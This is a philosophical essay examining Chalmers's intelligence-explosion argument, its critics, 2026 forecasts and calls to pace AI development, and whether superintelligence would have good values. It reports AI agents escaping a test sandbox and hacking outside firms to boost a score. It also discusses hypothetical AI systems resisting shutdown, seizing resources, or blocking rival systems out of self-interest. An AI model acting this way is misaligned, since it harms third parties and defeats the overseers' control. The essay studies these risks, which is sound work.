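# David Chalmers on the singularity and the values of superintelligent AI

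## The argument from human-level AI to superintelligence

In the sense that matters most to philosophers, the technological singularity, or intelligence explosion, is a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of systems designs a more intelligent one. The statistician I. J. Good gave the basic argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed humans at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. Such a machine, which Good called "the last invention that man need ever make", could build a better machine than any human could. That machine could then build a still better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

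For more than forty years the idea was discussed mostly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, had been interested in it since he was a graduate student in an AI laboratory in the early 1990s. He gave a talk on it at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York and then wrote it up for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* as *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). The paper sets out Good's reasoning as premises and a conclusion, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false and why. The conclusion is only that superintelligence will come. Chalmers treated the question of whether it would be good or dangerous separately.

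The journal later published 26 commentaries, including nine by academic philosophers, eight by AI researchers, and others by an economist, a physicist and a neuroscientist. Chalmers answered them in 2012 in *The Singularity: A Reply*, where he roughly counted their positions. About four wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, and another eleven or so leaned towards it or at least discussed it sympathetically. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jesse Prinz and the economist Robin Hanson seemed to him mildly sceptical. About seven were thoroughly sceptical, but only three of them engaged with his premises in detail.

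### The three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Equivalence: before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. Extension: if AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
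3. Amplification: if AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence before too long. He conservatively takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or an unwillingness to continue. He deliberately keeps this definition narrow because the conclusion would be close to a tautology if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity.

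Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly by appealing to brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense of a system of parts that obey laws, and that humans will eventually be able to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. A system that behaves like that counts as AI. John Searle and Ned Block had argued that such an emulation might have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. Roger Penrose had argued that no computation can capture human thought, but he allows that the brain is a physical mechanism of some kind, and Chalmers's argument does not require AI to run on an ordinary computer. The remaining objection is a strong Cartesian dualism, on which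 nonphysical processes steer the brain and nobody can reproduce them. Chalmers has sympathy for some forms of dualism but sees little evidence for this one.

The second support is evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. Humans have foresight, so they should be able to produce intelligence much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in this argument in their commentary. Even if evolving intelligence takes extraordinary luck, any creatures able to ask about it would have ancestors who had that luck, so its evolution on Earth is little evidence of how hard it is to evolve. Chalmers thought the argument survived, but he made it secondary to emulation.

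Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and wholehearted sceptic, argued from computability theory that a machine of one computational class can never create a machine of a higher class, so ordinary AI can never lead to AI++. Chalmers replies that intelligence, as people ordinarily understand it, does not track computational class. Mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, which could also include systems much more intelligent than Einstein. Hanson objected that the conclusion is too weak to be interesting, because average IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and culture keeps developing, so superintelligence would arrive anyway. Chalmers replies that his conclusion includes a time limit. At three points a decade, scores would rise by 90 points in 300 years, which might bring human intelligence to the level of AI+ but would be far smaller than the gap between a mouse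 and a human.

To support the extension premise, Chalmers introduces the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation by itself is not obviously extendible either, because copying a brain more faithfully does not make the copy more intelligent than the original. Direct programming, artificial evolution and machine learning all look extendible, and Chalmers expected that even an emulation would help people find an extendible method.

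AI has developed through machine learning, which has so far extended well. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) revisited four drivers of progress he had identified in March 2025: initial training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, letting a model compute for longer on each question, and software that turns models into agents. All four were still working. This is decent evidence for the extension premise, which requires only that the method extend a short way past the human level, not indefinitely.

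### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise rests on Good's reasoning, which Chalmers turns into a mathematical induction. He calls the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and uses δ for the gap in intelligence between them. Each later system in the series must exceed its creator's intelligence by at least δ. If every AIₙ produces an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters, and if enough such steps add up to superintelligence, then AI+ leads to AI++.

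Whether the steps add up to superintelligence depends partly on how intelligence is measured. An explosion disappears on some measures, because a logarithmic scale can flatten almost any curve. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit ordinary judgments of intelligence reasonably well. He also suggests treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times.

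Chalmers argues that each AIₙ should be able to produce an AIₙ₊₁ because of the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a system 10% more intelligent than its creator can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. If returns diminish instead, a 10% gain might yield only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table starts both cases from an intelligence of 1.

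| Generation | Gain stays at 10% | Gain halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 |

With steady gains, intelligence passes the hundredfold mark at the 49th generation. If the gains halve each generation, it levels off about 21% above the start. Some cases in between would be nearly as bad for the argument. If the gain in each generation were 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%), intelligence would have no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations.

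Chalmers notes that the thesis needs to hold only within some class of systems that humans can build, and only for as many generations as superintelligence requires. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough.

Chalmers gave three reasons to accept the argument. It would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the upper limit of possible intelligence. Designers can also sometimes see a promising design well beyond small improvements on what exists, and go straight to it. And small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results. Alan Turing designed a computer, for example, while an average person designs nothing important. Chalmers thought that a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would, if anything, lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10%.

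### The argument without "intelligence"

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing, or that one scale could cover both humans and machines. One version of Chalmers's argument needs neither assumption. It uses two capacities, G and H, which may be different. G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more G are at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. H is a capacity that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of scientific reasoning.

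Let G′(x) be the highest level of G that system x can give to a system it creates. Chalmers says that G strictly tracks G′ if, whenever system a has more G than system b, the ratio G′(a)/G′(b) is at least as large as G(a)/G(b). Suppose humans, labeled AI₀, can create an AI₁ with δ times their own G, where δ is greater than 1. By strict tracking, AI₁ can give AI₂ at least δ times as much G as humans could give AI₁, so AI₂ can have at least δ times the G of AI₁. The same reasoning applies to each later system, so G grows without limit as long as the tracking holds.

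The argument requires only a looser link between G and H, in which for any level of H, some level of G guarantees it. If a hundredfold rise in H took a thousandfold rise in G, an explosion in which G grew 10% per generation would need 73 generations to produce it.

This version makes clear that an explosion in one ability does not automatically bring an explosion in all of them. Chalmers thinks scientific ability is more likely than happiness to rise along with a self-amplifying capacity, though he adds that a better designer might be better at creating happy systems even if it were no happier itself. The restatement still depends on proportionality, because strict tracking between G and G′ is the proportionality thesis with design ability in place of intelligence.

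### Diminishing returns

The AI researcher Drew McDermott came closest to this point in the symposium. In *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012), he objected that if each increase is exponentially smaller than the one before, the series reaches a limit, as in the right-hand column of the table. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude this case, because a system counts as AIₙ₊₁ only if it exceeds its creator by at least δ.

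This is correct as a defence of the logic, but it doesn't settle much, because defining the next system in the series doesn't show that anyone can build it. If returns diminish, the series stops early, and the premise that every AIₙ produces an AIₙ₊₁ is false. Chalmers accepts that McDermott could have challenged that premise.

McDermott also argued that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that only the step from AI to AI+ relies on extending a method, and that more intelligent systems would find new ones. As a fallback, he argued that even near the limits of intelligence, speed and numbers alone could produce something close to superintelligence. He asked the reader to imagine a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years.

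After answering McDermott, Chalmers called it a "mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he suspected that the success of his argument depended largely on it. The best test of the thesis he reports is a parody suggested by a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. The parody defines a superteacher as one who surpasses every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, probably because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because the human brain limits how good any pupil can become. An advocate of the intelligence explosion has to show that designing AI is different from teaching.

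Twelve years later, the philosopher David Thorstad took up the neglected question in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad grants that human-level AI may arrive and that the concept of general intelligence makes sense, and attacks only the assumptions about growth. The central objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and only a huge increase in money and staff kept the trend going. Thorstad adds that one bottleneck can slow a whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation can be made faster and the last tenth can't, the whole will never run more than ten times as fast. Physical limits also constrain growth. And in fields from chess to weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced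 roughly linear gains in performance.

Thorstad's criticism of the Turing example is hard to answer. The example covers only one moment at the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, but Chalmers needs proportionality to hold over many generations. It also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Switching to the version with G doesn't fix the example, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

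The evidence from research productivity is less one-sided than Thorstad suggests. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive, but chip density kept doubling because research effort grew fast enough to compensate. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would supply the growing effort. Thorstad replies that ideas run out because of the nature of the problem, no matter who works on it. That is true, but the outcome depends on whether effort or difficulty grows faster.

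The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought give a similar answer in *Rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. For the strong version, they offer a mathematical model of when rapid growth would occur and evidence from machine learning. By default, the model assumes that doubling effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers.

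A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum challenged that assumption, arguing that two copies of one system are not like two people with different training and ideas, and that a company staffed by clones would share every blind spot. Kirk-Giannini answered with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher whom a laboratory could duplicate at will. He argued that the copies could retrain and specialise, while a laboratory that keeps hiring humans has to settle for weaker candidates. The commenter agreed that a few copies of Ava would increase output roughly in proportion to their number, but expected diminishing returns after that. Neither had data on the case that matters, which is large numbers of AI researchers working together.

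### Timing

In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. He thought that software was the bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He cited bolder predictions from Good, who had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI by 2030.

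Chalmers stipulated a gap of decades between human-level AI and what comes next, but thought that years would not be unreasonable. He leaned towards the shorter figure in a public conversation with Dennett, *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Dennett and Chalmers 2019), where he talks about what would follow the first human-level AI on a scale of a year or so. This forecast does not include a date for human-level AI itself.

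Forecasts from late 2026 are far shorter than Chalmers's from 2010. In August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported timelines only slightly shorter than before (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, meaning roughly that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI would be close to what Chalmers calls AI+, and would arrive more than a decade before he expected even human-level AI.

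The main reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues used these estimates to derive an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors and could not say with confidence why the model had been wrong.

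The estimate does fix one weakness in Chalmers's case by showing that the systems of 2026 measurably speed up the design of their successors, whereas Turing's computers did no design work. But a speed-up of 1.7 measures design ability at one point, and Chalmers's proportionality thesis is about how that ability changes as systems improve. If each generation made research 1.7 times as fast as the one before, but each improvement took twice as much research as the last, every step would take about 18% longer than the previous one, and there would be no intelligence explosion.

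In another, more relevant calculation, the group infers that the boost AI gives to software research has recently been growing by a larger factor with each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. That looks like more than proportionate growth. But the calculation covers only a short stretch of the curve, so Thorstad's complaint about local evidence still applies, and it relies partly on AI developers' reports of their own productivity. The index also has no natural unit. If the upper end of its scale were stretched, the same data would show each point adding less than the one before. Chalmers raised this difficulty about measures of intelligence in 2010.

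## Motives that could prevent an intelligence explosion

Even if the proportionality thesis is true and each generation of AI systems could design a better one, an intelligence explosion still requires the systems to do so. Chalmers allows for this with the qualifier "absent defeaters". He explains in a footnote that he assumes someone with the capacity to do something will do it if they have enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. He argues only for the capacity in his premises and leaves all claims about motives and circumstances to the qualifier.

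Defeaters must be absent at every step from AI+ to superintelligence, because "can produce" implies "will produce" by definition only when there are none. In the example where each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, if each of the 49 generations had an independent 2% chance of stopping, the chance of getting through all of them would be about 37%. The real chances would not be independent, because each system would help shape the motives of the next, and one system's refusal would not bind the others. Still, someone can accept all three premises and think that superintelligence will probably never arrive.

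### What the conclusion is worth

Chalmers considers the conclusion strong enough to be interesting even with the clause "absent defeaters" attached, and this seems right. The conclusion is false if returns to design ability diminish so fast that the explosion fails without any defeater. It therefore rules out the view, held by many sceptics, that superintelligence is beyond the reach of humans and their machines. If the argument is sound and superintelligence never comes, the cause will be a disaster, a shortage or somebody's decision. In that case, people who want to avoid superintelligence would have to act to prevent it, and could not count on it being too hard to build.

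Chalmers's argument is weakest on resource limits. He admits that the line between being unable to use a capacity and lacking it altogether is blurry, and that resource limits might fall on either side. He says this won't matter much for his purposes, but it matters more than he allows, because some of Thorstad's objections concern bottlenecks and physical limits. If an advocate may call every bottleneck a defeater, no evidence of bottlenecks can count against the conclusion, which is then once again close to a tautology. A fairer rule would treat a power failure or a lack of money as a defeater, and general limits on what research can achieve as evidence against the premises.

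Chalmers sorts the ways an explosion could fail into three groups. With structural obstacles, no ability amplifies itself, for instance because returns diminish. With correlation obstacles, some ability does amplify itself, perhaps programming, but few of the other abilities people care about improve with it. With manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, the capacity exists but nobody uses it.

Chalmers thinks manifestation obstacles are the most serious, and divides them into situational and motivational defeaters. The situational ones are disasters and shortages. He can't rule out a global war, a nanotechnological accident, or a disaster caused by AI systems themselves. He also notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources such as energy. But he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, which would probably also find new ways to exploit energy.

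### Reluctant humans and reluctant machines

Motivational defeaters can arise at any point on the way to an intelligence explosion. Before human-level AI exists, or soon after, most people may lose the desire to go further as the explosion draws closer. Governments may also prevent it by legal, financial or military means, though Chalmers doubts that they could do so indefinitely. Later, the AI+ systems themselves may decline to build successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they are intelligent enough to see that successors are not in their interests. They might also stop everyone else from building any.

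Chalmers does not spell out why creating successors might be against an AI+ system's interests, but the obvious reason is that a more intelligent system could replace or overrule its creator, which also worries humans. This risk would deter an AI+ less if it could pass its values on to a successor, which would then be a more capable ally. Without that ability, an AI+ that understood the risk might well refuse to build one. An AI+ might also improve itself instead of building a separate system, but a large enough change might not preserve its values either.

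Chalmers calls motivational defeaters the most likely kind, but he gives no separate argument for this and reaches it more or less by elimination. He has at least a first answer to the structural and correlation obstacles, and he expects resources to be sufficient. Disasters remain possible, but he doesn't estimate their probability. He has no comparable answer about motives because they depend on what future people and machines will want, which he finds hard to predict. He also thinks it is far from obvious that there will be any defeaters.

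The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, one of the wholehearted sceptics in the symposium, raised the related possibility that a machine might lack values altogether, which could slow the supposed explosion until it levelled off, as a shortage of resources could. As Chalmers reports it, Heylighen's only reason was that values require a rich environmental context. Chalmers replies that the worry then doesn't apply to AI that exists in such a context, and that designers can supply a body, a culture and other intelligent systems if intelligence needs them. This answers the reason Heylighen gave but leaves open whether a machine in a rich environment would come to value anything that favours building better machines, since it could have many values and no interest in AI research.

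### Whether one willing system is enough

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can reply that reluctance to build successors will prevent it only if every AI+ system is reluctant. Even if ninety-nine AI+ systems refuse, a hundredth that greatly values building successors will build one, and that one will build the next. Chalmers accepts that this may well be correct if the willing system is the first AI+. If it comes later, other AI+ systems may already control what it can do and may block the path to superintelligence.

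Being first is probably not enough, though. A system with a one-week lead has little time to build anything before rivals can interfere, so the length of its lead matters as much as the order. It also needs access to computers and energy, which other people or systems may own. And its successors must keep wanting successors, or the series ends. Chalmers's "singularity bomb" meets this last requirement. It is an AI+ whose main goal is to destroy the planet, and it builds ever more intelligent systems with the same goals until one of them succeeds. These systems want successors only as a means to their main goal, so the desire lasts until that goal is achieved.

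Chalmers's later discussion of prevention seems to weaken his own answer. In the symposium, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI+ system that would watch for attempts to build further AI+ and stop them until people understood the risks better. Chalmers objected that a nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence, so by the time a nanny reaches level *n*, an ordinary system will probably have reached level *n* + 1 and made it obsolete. A worldwide project with far more resources than any competitor might avoid this, but Chalmers doubted that such coordination is feasible, and one breakaway project could ruin it.

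If that is right, the controlling systems will tend to be less advanced than the systems they are supposed to control, which casts doubt on the idea that earlier AI+ systems would restrain a later one. The two positions are compatible, since ordinary AI+ systems might restrain a newcomer to protect their own interests, even if nobody built them as nannies. But prevention then depends on those systems' motives and on whether they cooperate.

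### Prinz and the simulation argument

In his commentary *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2012), Jesse Prinz considers the motives of the beings who may have created this world. He objects that the case for a singularity proves too much, because if that case is good, the singularity has probably happened already and humans are living inside one of its products.

The complaint relies on Nick Bostrom's argument in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001) that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably go extinct before reaching a "posthuman" stage of advanced technology, posthuman civilisations almost never run many simulations of their ancestors, or people like us are almost certainly in a simulation. His reasoning is mostly arithmetic. He estimated that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take at most about 10³⁵ operations, and that a computer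 with the mass of a planet could perform 10⁴² per second. Such a computer could finish the simulation in at most about a ten-millionth of a second.

Let *x* be the average number of simulated histories for every unsimulated one. If all the histories contain about the same number of people, the share of people who live in simulations is *x*/(*x* + 1). Suppose only one civilisation in a thousand ever runs simulations, but it runs a million of them. Then *x* is 1,000, and 99.9% of people with experiences like ours live in simulations. Nobody can tell from the inside whether they are simulated, so Bostrom concludes that each person should take that share as the probability that they are.

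Going by Chalmers's summary, Prinz's argument then runs as follows:

1. If a singularity is likely, superintelligent beings will create many more simulated beings than there are unsimulated ones.
2. Humans are therefore probably simulated, and their creators are superintelligent.
3. If humans reached AI++, they would threaten those creators.
4. The creators will probably destroy humanity before that happens.

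If we live in a simulation, and someone outside it prefers that no superintelligence develop inside it, then a catastrophe is predictable. Chalmers counts catastrophe among the "defeaters" that could prevent an intelligence explosion. This defeater is situational from the human side, but its cause is the motive of someone outside the simulation.

Chalmers has some sympathy with Bostrom's argument but disputes its last step. He expects most simulations in the history of the universe to run unobserved. Superintelligent scientists could start millions of them at once, leave them running overnight and collect the statistics in the morning. The main danger to the creators is leakage, in which a simulated system influences the world outside, and the risk is greatest when someone is watching. If the creators can seal off their unobserved simulations, they have little to fear and no reason to destroy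 anyone, so Chalmers concludes that "our future is unthreatened".

This is a decent answer to the claim that the creators would act out of fear, but they could have other reasons to end a simulation. Bostrom had already mentioned the computing power it would need. A simulated civilisation that becomes posthuman builds enormous computers, perhaps with simulations of its own, and the machine outside has to do all that work as well. If this takes too much computing power, the creators should be expected to stop the simulation just before the posthuman stage, which is roughly where an intelligence explosion would take place. A fixed limit on computing time would do this automatically. In Chalmers's own picture, the simulation also ends, when the scientists come back in the morning for their statistics. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who later commented on Chalmers's book about simulated worlds,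 argues more generally in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* (2024) that anyone who supposes they are in a simulation should take seriously the chance that it is small or brief.

Prinz's argument has a bigger problem at an earlier step. Chalmers concludes only that superintelligence will come absent defeaters, which does not make it likely that many civilisations reach it. Even if many do, they must also want to simulate beings like us, and Bostrom's second possibility is that they don't. Bostrom recommended dividing one's belief roughly evenly among the three possibilities. According to Chalmers (2024), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith also doubts that humanlike simulated beings are numerous, partly because of simulators' motivations. Prinz needs superintelligent beings who are keen both to create civilisations and to destroy them in time. This is possible, but the case for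 an intelligence explosion does not make it probable.

Prinz also suggested that humans may destroy themselves in more ordinary ways, through disease, environmental damage or weapons. Chalmers answered, "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and said he was happy enough with the limited conclusion that there will be superintelligent AI if nothing prevents it. This reply is fair, but it depends entirely on that condition, since Chalmers's argument would still be sound even if Prinz were entirely right about the future.

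### Attempts at prevention in 2026

Human reluctance and active prevention stopped being hypothetical in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to raise their score on a security test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

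The statement's signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. As The Decoder pointed out, they want the ability to slow development, not a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quoted their reason for wanting outside help, which is that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". This is a prisoner's dilemma, because every company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each does better by racing, whatever the others do.

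Chalmers's footnote is about what "someone" with a capacity will do, which doesn't quite fit this case because several companies and countries have the capacity to build more intelligent AI. A motivational defeater has to affect all of them at once, while an explosion may need only one to continue. The advocate's reply that a single willing AI+ may be enough applies to humans too.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the statement and then went further. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which is the mechanism Good described. He added that calls for a slowdown in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to learn much from. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part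 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation, including speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement".

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a proposal under which a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. On the same day, OpenAI's founders proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. In Chalmers's terms, this would put a barrier between AI+ and AI++. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models entirely.

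David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford the fixed costs and startups can't. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September Sacks had told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and had argued for product liability instead of an approval regime. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that the commercial race is dangerous but did not want the industry to police itself, especially if led by the company that was winning. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. That is too strong for the other large developers, since OpenAI made its own proposal, but it fits Washington, where PBS News'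 *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had already found "political intransigence" in September. By the start of December, eleven weeks after the first essay, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws and no real enforcement. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, so a company can slow down alone, at least briefly.

When Chalmers discussed the singularity with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, someone asked whether the US government might try to prevent AI or AI+ because of the risks. Chalmers reports in a footnote that the consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed them first. The group reasoned that, from the American standpoint, Chinese AI+ would be far more dangerous than American AI+. Chalmers added that one might expect an arms race once governments recognized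 the stakes.

Amodei rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable" for much the same reason: authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely. So even a leading advocate of slowing down accepts the West Point argument against stopping, and proposes a delay instead. Such a delay would hardly affect Chalmers's conclusion. If each of the 49 generations had to wait 60 to 90 days, that would add roughly eight to twelve years, and Chalmers allowed decades. A government that blocked training would be a real defeater, but only if other governments did the same. In autumn 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can reduce the mistrust behind the West Point argument, but it does not commit either country to build more slowly.

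## Whether superintelligent systems would have good values

Chalmers leaves open whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad. It could end disease and poverty, but it could also destroy all sentient life. He distinguishes what is good for a particular person and those they care about from what is good from a neutral standpoint. If machines replaced humans altogether, it would plausibly be bad for humans, but he thinks there is a case that it would be good from the neutral standpoint, at least if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. When he warns of "disaster", he means disaster by human standards.

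### From values to disaster

Chalmers never numbers the premises of his case for danger as he did for the intelligence explosion, but they are easy to extract:

1. AI+ and AI++ systems will have values, meaning goals, desires or preferences of some kind.
2. In a world with AI++, its values will largely determine what happens.
3. If those values are neutral about something that people care about, the world will probably not preserve it in the long run.

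It follows that humans will probably not survive in the long run unless superintelligent systems positively value their survival.

Chalmers treats the first premise as a working assumption and admits that it may be a sort of anthropomorphism. The second follows fairly naturally from the definition of AI++, since humans would have no more influence over such a system than a field mouse has over whether a farmer ploughs. The third makes indifference nearly as dangerous as malice. His example is a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence. He thinks human survival would be uncertain even under a system that valued humans, if it valued them only as one kind of conscious or intelligent life among others.

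The third premise has a gap, because something can be neutral about human survival without threatening it, as the Moon is. An indifferent system harms people only if something it does for other reasons interferes with them, and Chalmers doesn't say what that would be when he discusses neutral values. He comes closest in a later section on AI systems with bodies, where he notes that they might compete with humans for space and energy.

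The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, and later Bostrom, argued that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. This idea is called instrumental convergence. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) retell Omohundro's example of a computer whose only goal is to play the best possible chess. The computer works out that more computing power would help, that it needs electricity, and that it can't play if someone switches it off. It may eventually conclude that the safest course is to take all the energy for itself or kill everyone. Chalmers cites Omohundro in a footnote, but only as further reading on how to constrain an AI's values.

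With this step added, the argument works much better for some goals than for others. A system whose goal is to prove one theorem needs a limited amount of computing and can then stop. Scientific progress has no such end point, so more energy is always useful. If a system starts with a millionth of the world's energy supply and doubles its use every five years, it will need the whole supply after a century. The argument also requires that taking what humans have be easier for the system than trading for it or looking elsewhere, which is plausible if the gap in power is as large as Chalmers supposes. So neutrality is dangerous when combined with an open-ended goal and a great deal of power, which is a narrower claim than Chalmers makes.

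### Hume, Kant and orthogonality

All this assumes that a system can be superintelligent and still not care about people. Chalmers connects the assumption to a disagreement between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. On the Humean view, a system can have any values, however intelligent and rational it is. A superintelligent system would then have whatever values it got from its designers or by accident when it was made, and greater intelligence would only make it better at pursuing them.

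On the Kantian view, some values are more rational than others, so a sufficiently intelligent system might reject its predecessors' values as irrational. Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If he was right and rationality rises with intelligence, an intelligence explosion would also bring a "morality explosion".

This argument that superintelligent systems would have good values requires that more intelligence bring more rationality, and that this rationality be Kant's kind, which may have morality built into it from the start. Chalmers raises doubts about both conditions. The link between intelligence and rationality looks especially weak in his framework, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone, and a system could produce brilliant designs without having anything Kant would recognise as practical reason.

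Supermoral systems would be safe for humans only if morality also favours keeping humans around. Chalmers writes that such systems would presumably be benign, but this is in tension with his remark that replacing humans might be good from a neutral standpoint. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), a reply to Müller and Cannon, the mathematician Olle Häggström takes up the problem by recalling a passage in which Bostrom supposes that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A perfectly moral superintelligence would then have strong reason to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are not very efficient at this, so humans would die. In case people could still choose the system's values, Bostrom suggested a compromise in which they would set aside the Milky Way for humans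 and give up almost everything else.

Chalmers leans towards Hume but says he can't be certain. He also points out that a Kantian world would make it harder for designers to control the values of later systems. The worst case may therefore lie between the two views, where intelligence makes a system's values unstable without moving them towards morality. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea of picturing a system's goals as moving through a space of possible goals as the system reflects on them. The goals can settle almost anywhere if Hume is right, but at only one point if the strong Kantian view is right. If there are several such points, designers have to start the system close enough to a good one.

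Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the modern relative of the Humean view, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. It is weaker than the Humean view because it concerns only intelligence, by which Bostrom roughly means skill at finding means to ends. The thesis would still hold if Kant were right about rationality, as long as a system could be intelligent without being rational in his sense. Müller and Cannon quote a note in which Bostrom says that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's theory of motivation either, because a stronger desire might outweigh moral beliefs even if those beliefs can motivate by themselves.

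The orthogonality thesis is also only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rightly warns that people defend this modest claim and then slide into a much stronger one about how likely hostile AI is. The thesis removes a reason for confidence that superintelligence will be good, but how often bad values occur depends on how people build the systems.

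### Two kinds of intelligence

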